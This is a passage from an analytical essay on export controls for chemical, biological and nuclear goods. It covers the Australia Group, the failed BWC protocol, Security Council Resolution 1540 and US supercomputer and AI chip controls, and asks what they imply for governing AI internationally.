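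2. An international body should judge whether a member is keeping its promises, rather than a rival government. For chemical weapons, the Movement says, that body is the OPCW.
3. A member in good standing should therefore face no restrictions from other members on peaceful trade. The Movement makes the same argument about nuclear trade, and here it calls for the removal of "any discriminatory restrictions".
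4. If transfers do need controls, all the members should negotiate them. A country that is refused medicines, vaccines or equipment should have somewhere to take its complaint, possibly a standing body.

The argument is orderly, but a state's good standing in a treaty is weaker evidence of compliance than the argument requires. The Soviet Union was one of the BWC's three founding depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty's official records, yet it ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme. Syria joined the CWC in 2013, and in their 2022 statement the Movement and China welcomed reports that all of Syria's declared chemical weapons had been destroyed. The Syrian government fell in December 2024. In May 2026 the OPCW's head reported a significant discovery of undeclared munitions, chemicals and equipment, so an exporter that had relied on Syria's declarations would have made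 a serious mistake.

This problem is worse in biology, where no international body checks members' compliance. "Good standing" under the BWC means little more than that a country has joined and nobody has proved that it broke the treaty. AI controls would face the same problem, because no existing inspectorate could certify a country's data centres.

Jointly negotiated controls also present a practical difficulty, because if members had to agree on the lists by consensus, a government with a secret weapons programme could keep any item it wanted to buy off them. That is a good reason not to give every buyer a veto, but it doesn't justify giving importers no say or refused buyers no appeal.

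The 2022 statement gives "unilateral coercive measures", which usually means sanctions, as its example of a discriminatory restriction, and it does not mention the Australia Group. Cuba, Iran and Venezuela complain about these measures most often, and their main dispute is with the United States. Richard Lennane, a former Australian diplomat who later ran the BWC's support office, writes in Revill and Garzón Maceda's collection that the most vocal countries on both sides have been those with bilateral grievances. As a result, he argues, Western governments hear any complaint about access as a plea on behalf of the latest "rogue state", and most developing countries feel that their own legitimate concerns have been dismissed.

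### Does the Group only carry out the treaties?

The Australia Group replies that its members are doing what the treaties require. Its *Relationship with the CWC and the BWC* cites Article III of the BWC and Articles I and VI of the CWC. The CWC articles forbid helping anyone make chemical weapons and require parties to prevent transfers for that purpose. A government could hardly meet these duties if it let companies sell nerve-agent ingredients to any buyer.

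This is a good defence of licensing, and many developing countries accept it in practice. Singapore and the Philippines, both in the Non-Aligned Movement, have adopted the Group's lists without joining it. But the treaties don't provide for a self-selected club to write the lists, so the duty to prevent transfers doesn't resolve the complaint about participation.

### Are few sales refused?

The Australia Group also claims on its website that its controls have a "minimal impact" on total trade. It says licensing affects sales only to a small number of countries where there is evidence of interest in chemical or biological weapons or a risk of diversion to terrorists. The Group does not publish a count of refusals that outsiders could use to check these claims.

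Some American figures allow a partial check of the Group's claim. They are old and cover only one member, but they come from government auditors with access to the files. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *The Export Licensing Process for Chemical and Biological Commodities* (2005) reports that exporters submitted 1,803 applications for such goods in fiscal year 2003 and that the government refused 23 that year, or a little over 1%. These figures support the Group's claim as far as formal refusals are concerned.

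Getting a licence still took an average of 43.7 days in the auditors' sample of 82 applications. When government departments disagreed about an application and sent it to a higher committee, that committee took another 51 days on average. Most American export licences also came with conditions, which officials could choose from a list of 55 standard ones. A chemical plant that takes years to build can tolerate a six-week wait, but a laboratory that needs test materials during an outbreak cannot.

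As in the nuclear trade, counts of refused licences miss the sales for which nobody applied for one. According to Lennane, health workers and researchers in many developing countries routinely have trouble getting biological materials and equipment, and this is "almost never" because a government has denied a licence. A supplier may decide that a small order isn't worth the paperwork, even if approval is certain. It may also not apply because it doubts that it would get approval, which is one reason Western governments can cite so few refusals. Freight companies may turn down regulated cargo altogether, especially for less profitable destinations. Lennane describes this as a systemic effect that no government intended.

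Lennane based his account on long experience rather than measurement, and he proposed a body to collect the missing data. His account still explains how exporters can report almost no refusals while importers report that they can't get the goods, with both telling the truth. A licensing system for AI chips could produce the same result, particularly for small buyers in countries where Nvidia or a cloud company earns little.

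The American audit also supports part of the discrimination complaint. The State Department reported no refusals to the Group between 1996 and 2001, and it withheld 10 of the 23 from 2003. Its unwritten policy was to report only refusals of exports to non-member countries, and the auditors found nothing in the Group's rules to support this. As a result, other sellers could be warned about a refused buyer in a non-member country but not about one in a member country, even if the two had behaved the same way.

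### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1994 the BWC's members set up talks on a protocol, an additional treaty that would provide for declarations, laboratory visits and investigations. Cooperation under Article X was one of the four main subjects in the talks' mandate and became one of the most bitterly contested.

Several Non-Aligned governments wanted a procedure for settling disputes over refused exports, but Western governments would not let an international body overrule their licensing decisions. In November 2000, China, Cuba, India, Indonesia, Iran, Mexico and Pakistan submitted a paper on refused transfers that proposed consultation and clarification as a first step. Under the compromise draft that the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, produced in 2001, a member could take a complaint about Article X to the protocol's executive council. The council could review the matter and make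 recommendations but could not order anyone to sell.

The compromise satisfied neither side. In May 2001, China, Cuba, Indonesia, Iran, Libya, Pakistan and Sri Lanka called for negotiations to resume on the older text, which still contained the competing proposals. On 25 July the United States rejected the protocol altogether, and the talks collapsed.

The dispute over export controls took up years of negotiation and reduced support for the draft, but it probably did not decide the outcome by itself. The United States mainly objected that visits would not catch a determined violator and could expose American biodefence work and company secrets. It might well have rejected even a protocol that left export controls alone.

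The collapse left the United States in an awkward position on licensing. It had rejected an imperfect inspection system that might have helped members show they were complying, yet it kept restricting exports partly because it couldn't be sure they were. The critics also lost, because even a council that could only make recommendations would have given refused buyers a hearing, and they still have no such body.

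### Cooperation and compliance in the working group since 2023

For two decades afterwards, BWC members mostly avoided negotiating on verification. In December 2022 they created a working group to strengthen the convention, and the group began work in 2023. Its mandate includes international cooperation as well as compliance and verification. Members also agreed to establish two mechanisms, one for cooperation under Article X and one for reviewing advances in science.

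*How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance* (Revill, 2024) describes an encouraging start, with three days of constructive talks in December 2023 that got past the impasse left by the failed protocol. But because members decide by consensus, governments that care mostly about cooperation and those that care mostly about verification each have a reason to hold back on the other's priority until they get something in return.

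Canada and the Philippines, which coordinate the talks on cooperation, drafted a compromise. A 20-member steering group would manage an assistance programme, with a trust fund for voluntary contributions from governments. The mechanism would help countries find partners, training and equipment. It would have no power to rule on refused exports, which was the demand that had caused the most trouble in 2001. Iran and the Movement continued to press for a stronger body.

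In December 2024 the working group's chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, proposed approving the cooperation and science mechanisms before turning to the other subjects. The plan had broad support but did not win consensus. By August 2025 he was working from a single draft that covered every topic in the mandate, which put cooperation and compliance back in the same package.

The exporters now say they want progress on all the items, and after its June 2026 meeting in Paris the Australia Group (2026) encouraged progress on compliance, verification and both mechanisms by name. Its members would give up fairly little by supporting a cooperation body, since the Canadian and Philippine model does not affect their licensing decisions.

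Members had still not agreed by December 2026. On 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the working group in Geneva that the convention had no dedicated mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). He also warned that AI was making the means to develop biological weapons easier to obtain. The next review conference is due in 2027.

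Even if members create the mechanism, they may disagree about what counts as help. The Australia Group's standing offer of assistance under Article X is to help countries write and run export controls. That is useful to a government that wants to be a trusted buyer, but it does little to address a complaint about export controls. Einas Mohammed, a UN official who contributed to Revill and Garzón Maceda's collection, gives a similar example of countries asking for equipment and being offered advice.

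### India's move from critic to member

India and Mexico were among the seven countries that submitted the November 2000 paper on refused transfers. Mexico joined the Australia Group in 2013, and India joined in January 2018.

Membership of the Australia Group gave India a vote on the control lists, access to confidential information about suspicious buyers and easier trade. In April 2018 the American licensing agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2018), amended its rules to recognise India as a member. Under those rules, members can buy many of the listed chemicals and machines without the licence that other countries need.

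Indian commentary on the Group has also changed. *Australia Group*, an earlier article from the defence institute MP-IDSA, observed that a single dominant power's thinking sometimes plays a prominent role in shaping the Group's activities. The institute's 2025 article calls the Group "indispensable" for coordinating restrictions and raises the concern that its voluntary rules may not be applied uniformly. These are individual authors' views rather than the Indian government's, but the concern about uneven application is one that a member would have.

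Other factors besides membership probably contributed to the change. India had been drawing closer to the United States since 2005, and its chemical and pharmaceutical companies had become large exporters with an interest in being trusted. India also had to meet the Group's standards before it could join, so the prospect of joining may have influenced it more than membership itself. Its support has remained limited. It has abstained on the General Assembly resolutions that criticise such groups rather than voting against them, while Kazakhstan, which follows the Group's rules without being a member, voted for them.

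Kazakhstan is an "adherent", a status the Group created in 2014 for countries that promise to follow its guidelines and lists but don't get a vote. The only other adherents are Albania and Montenegro, which both joined in 2025. Brockmann suggests that the benefits of adherence are vague and that governments may see it as second-class membership. Many countries have copied the lists without becoming adherents, so they evidently object less to the rules than to making a formal promise for so little in return.

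To become a full member of the Australia Group, a country must make, export or tranship the controlled goods, and all existing members must agree. India qualified easily, but a country that only buys the goods does not. The AI exporters could offer India a similar place in a supplier group for chips and models, but Malawi would not qualify under the Australia Group's criteria.

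## Resolution 1540 and law made by the Security Council

In resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, the United Nations Security Council ordered every UN member to adopt export controls and other laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A supplier group can refuse to sell to a country, but it has no such power to make that country pass laws. The resolution required governments that had objected to other countries' export controls for decades to run their own.

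### How a decision binds a country that had no vote

The Council's power comes from the UN Charter. Under Article 25, every UN member agrees to "accept and carry out" the Council's decisions. Once the Council finds a threat to peace, Chapter VII lets it order measures such as trade bans under Article 41, or authorise force under Article 42. Article 103 puts duties under the Charter above those under any other treaty. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. No parliament has to ratify a resolution, and a government cannot withdraw from it as it could from a treaty.

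When the Security Council "decides" in a resolution that states shall do something, they must do it, but most lawyers treat "calls upon" as a recommendation.

Every government accepted the Charter when it joined the UN, so in one sense it has consented to whatever the Council decides. The objectors answer that they agreed to let the Council handle crises. For most of its history the Council used Chapter VII that way, as when it imposed sanctions on Iraq for invading Kuwait in 1990. A permanent rule for all countries about a general kind of danger is much closer to legislation.

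The Council first used the power broadly in this way in resolution 1373. It adopted the resolution unanimously on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, in a meeting that lasted about five minutes. The resolution ordered all states to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' money, and asked them to report within 90 days to a new Counter-Terrorism Committee. Within about two years, all 191 countries then in the UN had sent a first report.

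Each report is only a government's own account of its laws. Governments became less enthusiastic in later rounds of reporting, and many missed the deadlines for answering follow-up questions. India complained in 2004 that the resolution had produced repetitive reporting and burdensome bureaucracy without matching practical results.

### A text written by the five permanent members

In September 2003, US President George W. Bush asked the Council for a resolution against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The existing treaties mostly bind governments, but his administration was worried about terrorists and private traffickers. The next month, American and European officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which helped expose the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. A Malaysian factory had made the parts, apparently without breaking any Malaysian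 law.

The five permanent members first negotiated among themselves, for five months according to Pakistan and six according to Germany. *Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan, 2005) describes how the text changed from a general initiative against proliferation into a narrower code of conduct that the five could agree on. China got the others to remove a reference to interdiction, the stopping and searching of suspect cargo. The other ten Council members then had about four weeks to negotiate changes.

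France, the Philippines, Romania, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States sponsored the final draft. The Philippines, a member of the Non-Aligned Movement, had spoken as an outsider in the debate six days before the vote, sympathetic to the draft but uneasy about it. China supported the resolution without sponsoring it.

### What every state has to do

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* (2004) defines a non-state actor as a person or organisation acting without any state's lawful authority. Its first three paragraphs contain the main duties:

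- Paragraph 1: States must give no support to non-state actors that try to obtain, make, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles and other unmanned systems designed to deliver them.
- Paragraph 2: States must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to do any of this, and that also cover attempts, accomplices and financing.
- Paragraph 3: States must control "related materials" inside their borders. They must keep account of them, protect them physically, police the border, and regulate exports, transit, transhipment, brokering and financing, with penalties for violations.

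Paragraph 3 is by far the most demanding. It can affect even a country that makes nothing dangerous, because someone else's goods may pass through its ports. South Africa pointed out that because so many of the materials are dual-use, the rules could apply to hospitals, universities, veterinary clinics and agricultural research centres.

The resolution requires countries to have "appropriate effective" laws but does not define that standard. It defines related materials as those that could be used for the weapons and are either "covered by relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or on a national control list. It does not name the arrangements, but the obvious candidates are supplier groups such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group. Paragraph 6 calls on states to develop control lists "when necessary".

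The Council also set up the 1540 Committee, made up of all fifteen Council members, and asked every state to submit a first report within six months.

### The debate of 22 April 2004

Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland asked for a public debate before the vote. The United Nations' *Speakers in Security Council Debate on Weapons of Mass Destruction Express Doubts* (2004) lists speakers from 51 countries, more than a quarter of the membership. Speakers widely supported the aim of keeping these weapons from terrorists, but they disagreed about who could make the rules and what the rules would cost.

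Several governments denied that the Council could legislate. In the morning record of the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), Indonesia argued that states can only take on legal obligations voluntarily. Iran objected that the Charter does not let the Council "act as a global legislature". Cuba wanted obligations to come only from treaties that states had negotiated, signed and ratified. India asked who would monitor the monitors, and warned that the Council was taking power from the General Assembly, where every country has a vote.

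Algeria was more accommodating. It agreed that the Charter gives the Council no general mandate to legislate, but accepted an exception because the threat was urgent and no binding rules existed. It wanted treaty negotiations to run alongside the resolution. In the afternoon record of the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), Egypt asked for the measures to last only until states could conclude an agreement.

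Malaysia, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, was milder than many of the Movement's members. It did not dispute the draft's intent and thought the draft could help fill a gap in the treaties. It asked the Council not to rush, to define the resolution's terms and the committee's mandate, and to treat the resolution as a basis for negotiating a treaty later.

The sponsors' best argument was that a treaty would take too long. Britain maintained that only the Council could act fast enough, and that the controls should not wait for treaty talks that might never succeed. Singapore, also in the Movement, agreed that a treaty would be ideal but said it could take years. The biological weapons protocol's collapse in 2001 supported the sponsors, but Pakistan used the collapse against them, complaining, without naming the United States, that the text had been summarily rejected.

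Some rich countries had doubts about the procedure too. Switzerland thought the Council should legislate only in exceptional circumstances and to meet an urgent need, and Japan urged it not to undermine the stability of international law. Spain supported the draft and was unusually frank in saying that the Council was "legislating for the entire international community". The legal scholar Stefan Talmon argued in *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005) that the Council may make general rules to preserve peace, within limits such as necessity and proportionality. On the law alone, Algeria's position and Talmon's seem easier to defend than denying outright that the Council can legislate, since Article 25 does not exclude general rules.

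The reference to Chapter VII caused more immediate fear, coming a year after the United States had invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist. Pakistan worried that the draft's phrase "to combat by all means" could be used to justify force. Cuba noted that American officials had accused it of biological weapons research. It also feared that Washington would treat the resolution as approval for the Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led effort to intercept suspect cargoes. Brazil and Algeria thought Article 25 was enough to make the resolution binding. If Chapter VII had to stay, they wanted it to cover only the first three paragraphs. The United States and Britain replied that the draft did not authorise enforcement, and Britain added that any enforcement would need a new Council decision.

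India called "indiscriminate technology denial to States with legitimate socio-economic needs" the flip side of export controls. It argued that such controls had often kept technology from responsible countries while failing to stop real proliferation. The Khan network gave weight to the claim that controls had failed, but because it had evaded weak controls, it was also a reason to strengthen them. Pakistan said that nobody could impose the lists of "closed regimes", such as the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, on countries outside them. Iran wanted the right to peaceful technology included in the binding part of the text, alongside the duties.

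Almost all the critics also wanted the nuclear powers to do more about their own weapons. Brazil asked for a balance between non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful cooperation. Egypt said that many countries would need technical and material help to comply, and that it was dangerous to use Chapter VII against failures a government could not control.

### What the sponsors changed

The draft went through three revisions. The table compares the main objections with the text the Council adopted.

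| Objection | Pressed by | Result in the final text |
|---|---|---|
| The resolution could alter existing treaty rights | Algeria, Brazil, Pakistan | Paragraph 5 rules this out for the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties |
| It could impose treaties on countries that had not joined them | India, Pakistan | References limited to each state's own treaties |
| The Council should not dictate national laws | Brazil, India, Pakistan | States legislate "in accordance with their national procedures", but they must legislate |
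| The committee had no clear mandate or time limit | Non-Aligned Movement, Algeria, Egypt | A reporting role and a limit of two years |
| Chapter VII was unnecessary or too broad | Non-Aligned Movement, Algeria, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan | Chapter VII still covers the whole resolution |
| Outsiders should not have to follow supplier groups' lists | Pakistan | The definition still refers to "arrangements" |
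| Peaceful use needed binding protection | Algeria, Iran | A general statement in the preamble |
| Disarmament needed equal weight | Non-Aligned Movement and most other critics | Mentioned in the preamble only |
| A negotiated treaty should follow | Non-Aligned Movement, Algeria, Egypt | No call for one |

Paragraph 5 was a smaller concession than it appears. The clause was already paragraph 11 of the draft that governments debated on 22 April, and the sponsors later moved it up. The United Nations' press release on the vote, *Security Council Decides All States Shall Act to Prevent Proliferation* (2004), still printed the old order. Pakistan explained that the sponsors had grouped the paragraphs beginning with "Decides" at its request, "for presentational purposes". The regrouping made the binding parts easier to identify without changing them.

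The clause still lets a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention argue that resolution 1540 leaves the convention's promise of peaceful trade intact. But the clause creates no new right to buy anything and no way to challenge a refusal, so it does not settle the old disagreement over what those treaties promise. It also does little for India, which has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

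The committee's time limit proved even weaker. The draft set it at six months, which several supporters of the resolution considered too short. The final text extended it to two years, which Pakistan welcomed as a limit, but the Council has kept renewing the committee since then. *Resolution 1540 renewal 'shows Security Council flexibility'*, WorldECR's 2022 report on the latest extension, gives the new end date as 30 November 2032, more than 28 years after the Council created the committee. A government bargaining over AI controls should put little trust in an expiry date that the Council can extend without that government's consent.

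### Why nobody voted against it

The Council adopted the resolution on 28 April by 15 votes to 0. Brazil and six members of the Non-Aligned Movement (Algeria, Angola, Benin, Chile, Pakistan and the Philippines) could together have blocked it by withholding their votes, which would have left it with eight of the nine it needed. But the Philippines was a sponsor, and Chile and Angola had backed the draft in the debate.

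Pakistan had been the harshest critic on the Council, but it voted for the resolution and explained why at the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004). It still held that the Council "cannot legislate for the world", and that a body whose permanent members keep nuclear weapons and a veto should not supervise disarmament. It voted yes because the sponsors had addressed the risks to Pakistan itself. The text did not oblige it to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The word "henceforth" made clear that the rules applied only to future conduct, which mattered to Pakistan because its nationals had just been caught running the Khan network. Pakistan also believed it already met most of the requirements, and it said it would accept no inspection of its nuclear sites.

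Pakistan had other reasons to avoid a quarrel with Washington. It was an important partner in the war in Afghanistan, and in March 2004 the United States had said it would designate Pakistan a major non-NATO ally. Pakistan's ambassador did not mention these reasons, and how much they mattered is a guess.

The others accepted the resolution with regrets. Algeria listed what it had not obtained, including a stronger reference to disarmament and a call for a treaty, but judged the text balanced overall. Brazil still saw no need to put the whole resolution under Chapter VII. None of them wanted to vote against keeping nerve gas from terrorists. The unanimous vote therefore reflected real support for the aim, but it is much weaker evidence that these governments accepted the Council as a legislator.

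The United States gave Cuba some grounds for its suspicion within minutes of the vote. The US ambassador cited the resolution's call for cooperative action against trafficking and praised the Proliferation Security Initiative as valuable "in this regard". The United States was already using the resolution as political support for stopping ships, although the resolution did not authorise anyone to do so.

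### Reports came slowly

Only about sixty countries met the October 2004 deadline for first reports. By April 2006, two years after the vote, 129 had reported and 62 had not, most of them in Africa, the Caribbean and the South Pacific. Every UN member had reported within two years of resolution 1373. The number for 1540 reached 155 in 2008. In 2025 the 1540 Committee put it at 185, and eight countries had still not reported after 21 years.

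The Council imposed both resolutions under the same authority, Chapter VII, and most countries had no vote on either. Resolution 1373 followed an attack that had killed nearly 3,000 people. Its committee pressed governments that were late to report, and the United States and Britain followed the process closely. Resolution 1540 called for more technical information about a danger that most small countries considered remote, and it came while ministries were still answering questions about 1373. An AI resolution passed after a mass-casualty attack might get quick reports as well, but probably more because of the attack than because of the resolution's legal form.

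The 1540 Committee keeps a table for each country, with several hundred entries on laws and enforcement, and fills it in from reports and public sources. It used these tables in comprehensive reviews completed in 2010, 2016 and 2022. The committee found that recorded measures had increased steadily, but that laws on nuclear and chemical weapons were more complete than those on biological ones, and that countries had done less to control brokering, finance and delivery systems than to outlaw the weapons. About 140 countries had laws against the spread of the weapons by 2011, up from 65 in 2006.

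Those figures count only what is on paper, and a law against trafficking has little effect if no customs officer can recognise the goods. They also include laws that governments might have passed without 1540. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to pass national legislation to implement it, and in 2003, the year before the resolution, its inspectorate began a campaign to get them to do so.

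In 2025 the committee's chair, Eloy Alfaro de Alba of Panama, told the Council that full implementation "remains a long-term task", the United Nations reported. The Council had been using that phrase since the 2000s. In March 2026, three days before its annual briefing, the committee still had no chair, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026).

### The weak promise of help

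In paragraph 7, the Council recognises that some states may need assistance and "invites" others to offer it. Rich countries therefore have no obligation to help poor ones meet their binding duties under the resolution. The committee passes requests to possible donors and publishes offers, but it has no budget for border scanners or legal drafters.

Matching requests with offers has never worked well. Many early requests were too general for donors to act on, so the committee introduced a standard form in 2007. The underlying problem remained that donors have no obligation to respond. In 2016 and again in 2022, the Council asked the committee to strengthen its matching. UNODA's *1540er* (2026), a newsletter from the UN disarmament office, reports that Council members still pointed to uneven capacities and limited access to technical help, particularly in developing countries.

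Much of the practical help has come through programmes that donors run themselves. The US State Department and the European Union have trained licensing and customs officials around the world. These programmes have almost certainly done more for enforcement than the committee's matching service, but they let donors choose the recipients. Donors have good reason to prefer a busy transhipment port to a small country with little trade. That may be sensible for security, but it leaves the small country with the same legal duties and no help.

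### Why countries adopt export controls

In *Complying by Denying* (2011), Douglas Stinnett and co-authors compared export control systems in a few dozen countries and found that governments' capacity to build these systems explained the differences better than their security interests did. Export controls need trained officials, working courts and some knowledge of industry, and a government without them will fall short even if it wants to comply.

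The finding fits the reporting record, in which many of the late countries were small or poor. But countries with capable bureaucracies also tend to have advanced industries that benefit from a reputation as safe trading partners, and the effects of bureaucracy and industry are hard to separate in a sample of that size.

The individual cases suggest that interest matters too. Pakistan, India and Malaysia had all objected to the Council's method, but each adopted much of the resolution's content when it had its own reason to. Pakistan passed an export control law in September 2004, five months after telling the Council that it could not legislate for the world. India passed a law on weapons of mass destruction in 2005, while negotiating closer technology ties with the United States. Malaysia, which had presented the Non-Aligned Movement's doubts, did not pass its Strategic Trade Act until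 2010, after years of embarrassment over the centrifuge factory and shortly before a nuclear security summit in Washington.

Every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention chose to join it, yet in 2003, six years after it took effect, only about a third had passed laws covering all the main requirements. By contrast, states have done a good deal to implement Resolution 1540 without having formally consented to it. Money, trained staff and a government's own interests seem to matter more to implementation than formal consent does.

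That is somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants the Council to impose AI controls. But consent may still affect how hard officials work to carry out the law once it exists, and counting statutes would not reveal a government that licenses exports carelessly because it considers the rules foreign. The 2004 bargain also left a grievance that the Non-Aligned Movement was still raising in 2025.

### What would be different about AI

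Mexico told the Council in 2004 that it worried about the precedent for "other new issues on the world agenda", and binding AI controls would be that kind of issue. The laws that paragraph 2 requires already cover someone who uses an AI model to make a biological weapon for a terrorist group. If certain model weights could help someone develop such a weapon, a government could arguably also bring them under paragraph 3 by adding them to its national control list. The listing would bind only that country, and a general limit on compute or open-weight models would need a new resolution.

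A new resolution on AI would require much more than Resolution 1540 did. In 2004 the Council mostly reinforced existing bans, and no government claimed that private groups had a legitimate use for nerve gas or an atomic bomb. Companies, hospitals and universities use AI models every day, so limits on the models would directly affect lawful work. India's complaint about technology denial would then apply to the resolution's main purpose rather than to a side effect.

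The states that drafted Resolution 1540 also gave up little by adopting it. It did not restrict the permanent members' own weapons, and it required controls that most of them already had. AI limits strict enough to prevent another attack would have to cover American and Chinese companies. The two governments could use their vetoes to insist on an exemption, but that would make the charge of discrimination very easy to prove.

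The committee could also draw on decades of technical work. The supplier groups had lists of dangerous goods, and two international agencies had inspectors for nuclear and chemical materials. No comparable international list of dangerous AI models exists, and one based on training compute would soon be out of date as methods improved.

The most serious difference would be that slow implementation matters more for AI. Weapons-grade uranium is scarce and hard to move, so the world could tolerate a few dozen countries without proper controls for a decade, especially if they had little of the material. An open-weight model, however, can run on rented chips in any of those countries. If 129 countries had reported two years after a Council resolution on AI, the 62 that had not would include many where a group banned from using a model elsewhere could still run it.

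## Controls on chips and computing power

Running a downloaded AI model takes computing power. The United States limited sales of powerful computers to developing countries decades before it restricted AI chips, and those controls worked for a while but then mostly stopped.

### The Cray dispute and India's own supercomputers

In the mid-1980s India wanted a supercomputer from the American company Cray, mainly to forecast the weather. It could also help design nuclear weapons, and India had already exploded a nuclear device. Washington offered a weaker model, though people often describe its response as a flat refusal. In *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987), a written answer to the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house, the minister K. Natwar Singh said the United States would release the Cray XMP-14 but not the higher-capacity XMP-24. He added that the smaller machine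 met India's needs and used identical processors.

The sale came with strict conditions. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the machine stayed under direct American security at a New Delhi weather centre until 1994, and that Washington barred its use in space and nuclear research.

India had meanwhile started building its own supercomputers. In 1987 the government launched a national mission to develop them and created the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) to run it. The UN's industrial development agency, UNIDO, cites the delays in getting a Cray as a major motive, along with a belief that Indian engineers could do the job. C-DAC's PARAM machines, which first appeared in 1991, linked many modest processors instead of relying on a few very fast ones. By 1996 C-DAC had sold 30, including four abroad. India's main nuclear research centre and a defence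 laboratory, neither of which was allowed to use the Cray, also built their own machines.

Accounts differ on how good the PARAM was. A former C-DAC engineer, by then working for the company that sold Crays, told Martin and Raghuram that it gave inexact results on a weather program. C-DAC's director replied that the program was written for a Cray and that the PARAM had still met the benchmarks. Both men had a commercial interest in the question, so the nuclear research centre's plans are better evidence. The centre had its own machines, but in 1996 it was planning to buy a Cray as soon as Washington relaxed the rules. Years later, the slides of C-DAC's *Supercomputing in India* still showed Crays as the country's two fastest computers, both used for weather and climate research.

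The restrictions kept India's weapons scientists from using the best American computers, but they didn't stop the nuclear tests of 1998. A US Energy Department study found that a new nuclear state can design a simple bomb on personal computers, and that supercomputers help more once a country has test data. The restrictions therefore probably hindered India's weather forecasters more than its bomb designers.

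India could build the PARAM supercomputer because it could still import the processors, which came from a British company. AI chip controls apply to processors, so a country that wanted to repeat India's response would first have to make its own.

### The country tiers of the 1990s

In 1984 the United States and Japan, the main makers of supercomputers, agreed on safeguards for selling them to other countries. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, considers this system effective until the mid- to late 1980s, because the machines were large, few and dependent on the manufacturer for support. In 1993 the United States had to raise its threshold for defining a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), because ordinary processors had improved so much that office workstations reached the old one.

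In January 1996 the US government sorted the world into four tiers, which GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, describes:

| Tier | Countries | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly Western Europe and Japan | None |
| 2 | Much of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Central and Eastern Europe | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50 countries, including China, India, Israel and Russia | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, or from 2,000 for military or weapons-related ones |
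| 4 | Countries that Washington accused of supporting terrorism | Sales essentially prohibited |

The limits had some effect. The auditors found that tier 3 countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere without restrictions, because American companies dominated the market and Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls. China, India and Russia made their own computers, but these were believed to have limited capability.

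Seventeen American computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally, and an IBM subsidiary paid an $8.5 million fine. American officials could visit a computer after delivery to confirm where it was, but they could not tell from a visit what the owner used it for. China did not allow such visits.

Technology weakened the controls more than smuggling did. Buyers learned to link cheap computers into clusters that did a supercomputer's work, and by December 2000 GAO had concluded that this made the control system ineffective. The next month, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) moved tier 2 countries into tier 1 and raised the limit for tier 3 to 85,000 MTOPS. In 2006, GAO noted that India still needed a licence for the fastest machines.

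### How AI chip controls work

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and equipment for making them. The US government also claims authority over chips made abroad, including in Taiwan, if their makers used American technology or software. Almost every advanced chip factory uses these, so the claim covers nearly all advanced chips made outside China.

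Nvidia responded with chips for the Chinese market that computed just as fast but stayed under the limit by exchanging data with each other more slowly. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted those chips too. It also extended the licence requirement to several dozen other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, partly because Chinese buyers could obtain chips through them.

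The rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training AI models in 2023 and 2024, does about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. A chip needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if its performance is high for its area.

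### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended this system to the whole world in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It put countries into three groups:

- **Top group:** The United States and 18 close allies, including Japan, Taiwan, Britain and Germany, could buy with few restrictions.
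- **Middle group:** Most other countries could buy up to a national cap. The group included nearly all developing countries, but also Portugal, Switzerland and Israel, as the newsletter From the New World complained.
- **Bottom group:** China and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect a refusal.

India was in the middle group, and its cap for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so India could have bought about 50,000 of them over the three years. It could have bought only about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000. Elon Musk's company xAI had 100,000 H100s at a single site in Memphis by the end of 2024. The cap was the same for every country in the group, so India, with 1.4 billion people, could buy no more than Iceland.

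There were several ways around the cap. It could double if the Indian government made security commitments that satisfied the US government, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year did not count towards it. An Indian company that passed an American security review could buy the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips over two years, according to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). That was more than six times the cap for the whole country. A trusted company from the top group could place up to 7% of its worldwide AI capacity in a middle-group country.

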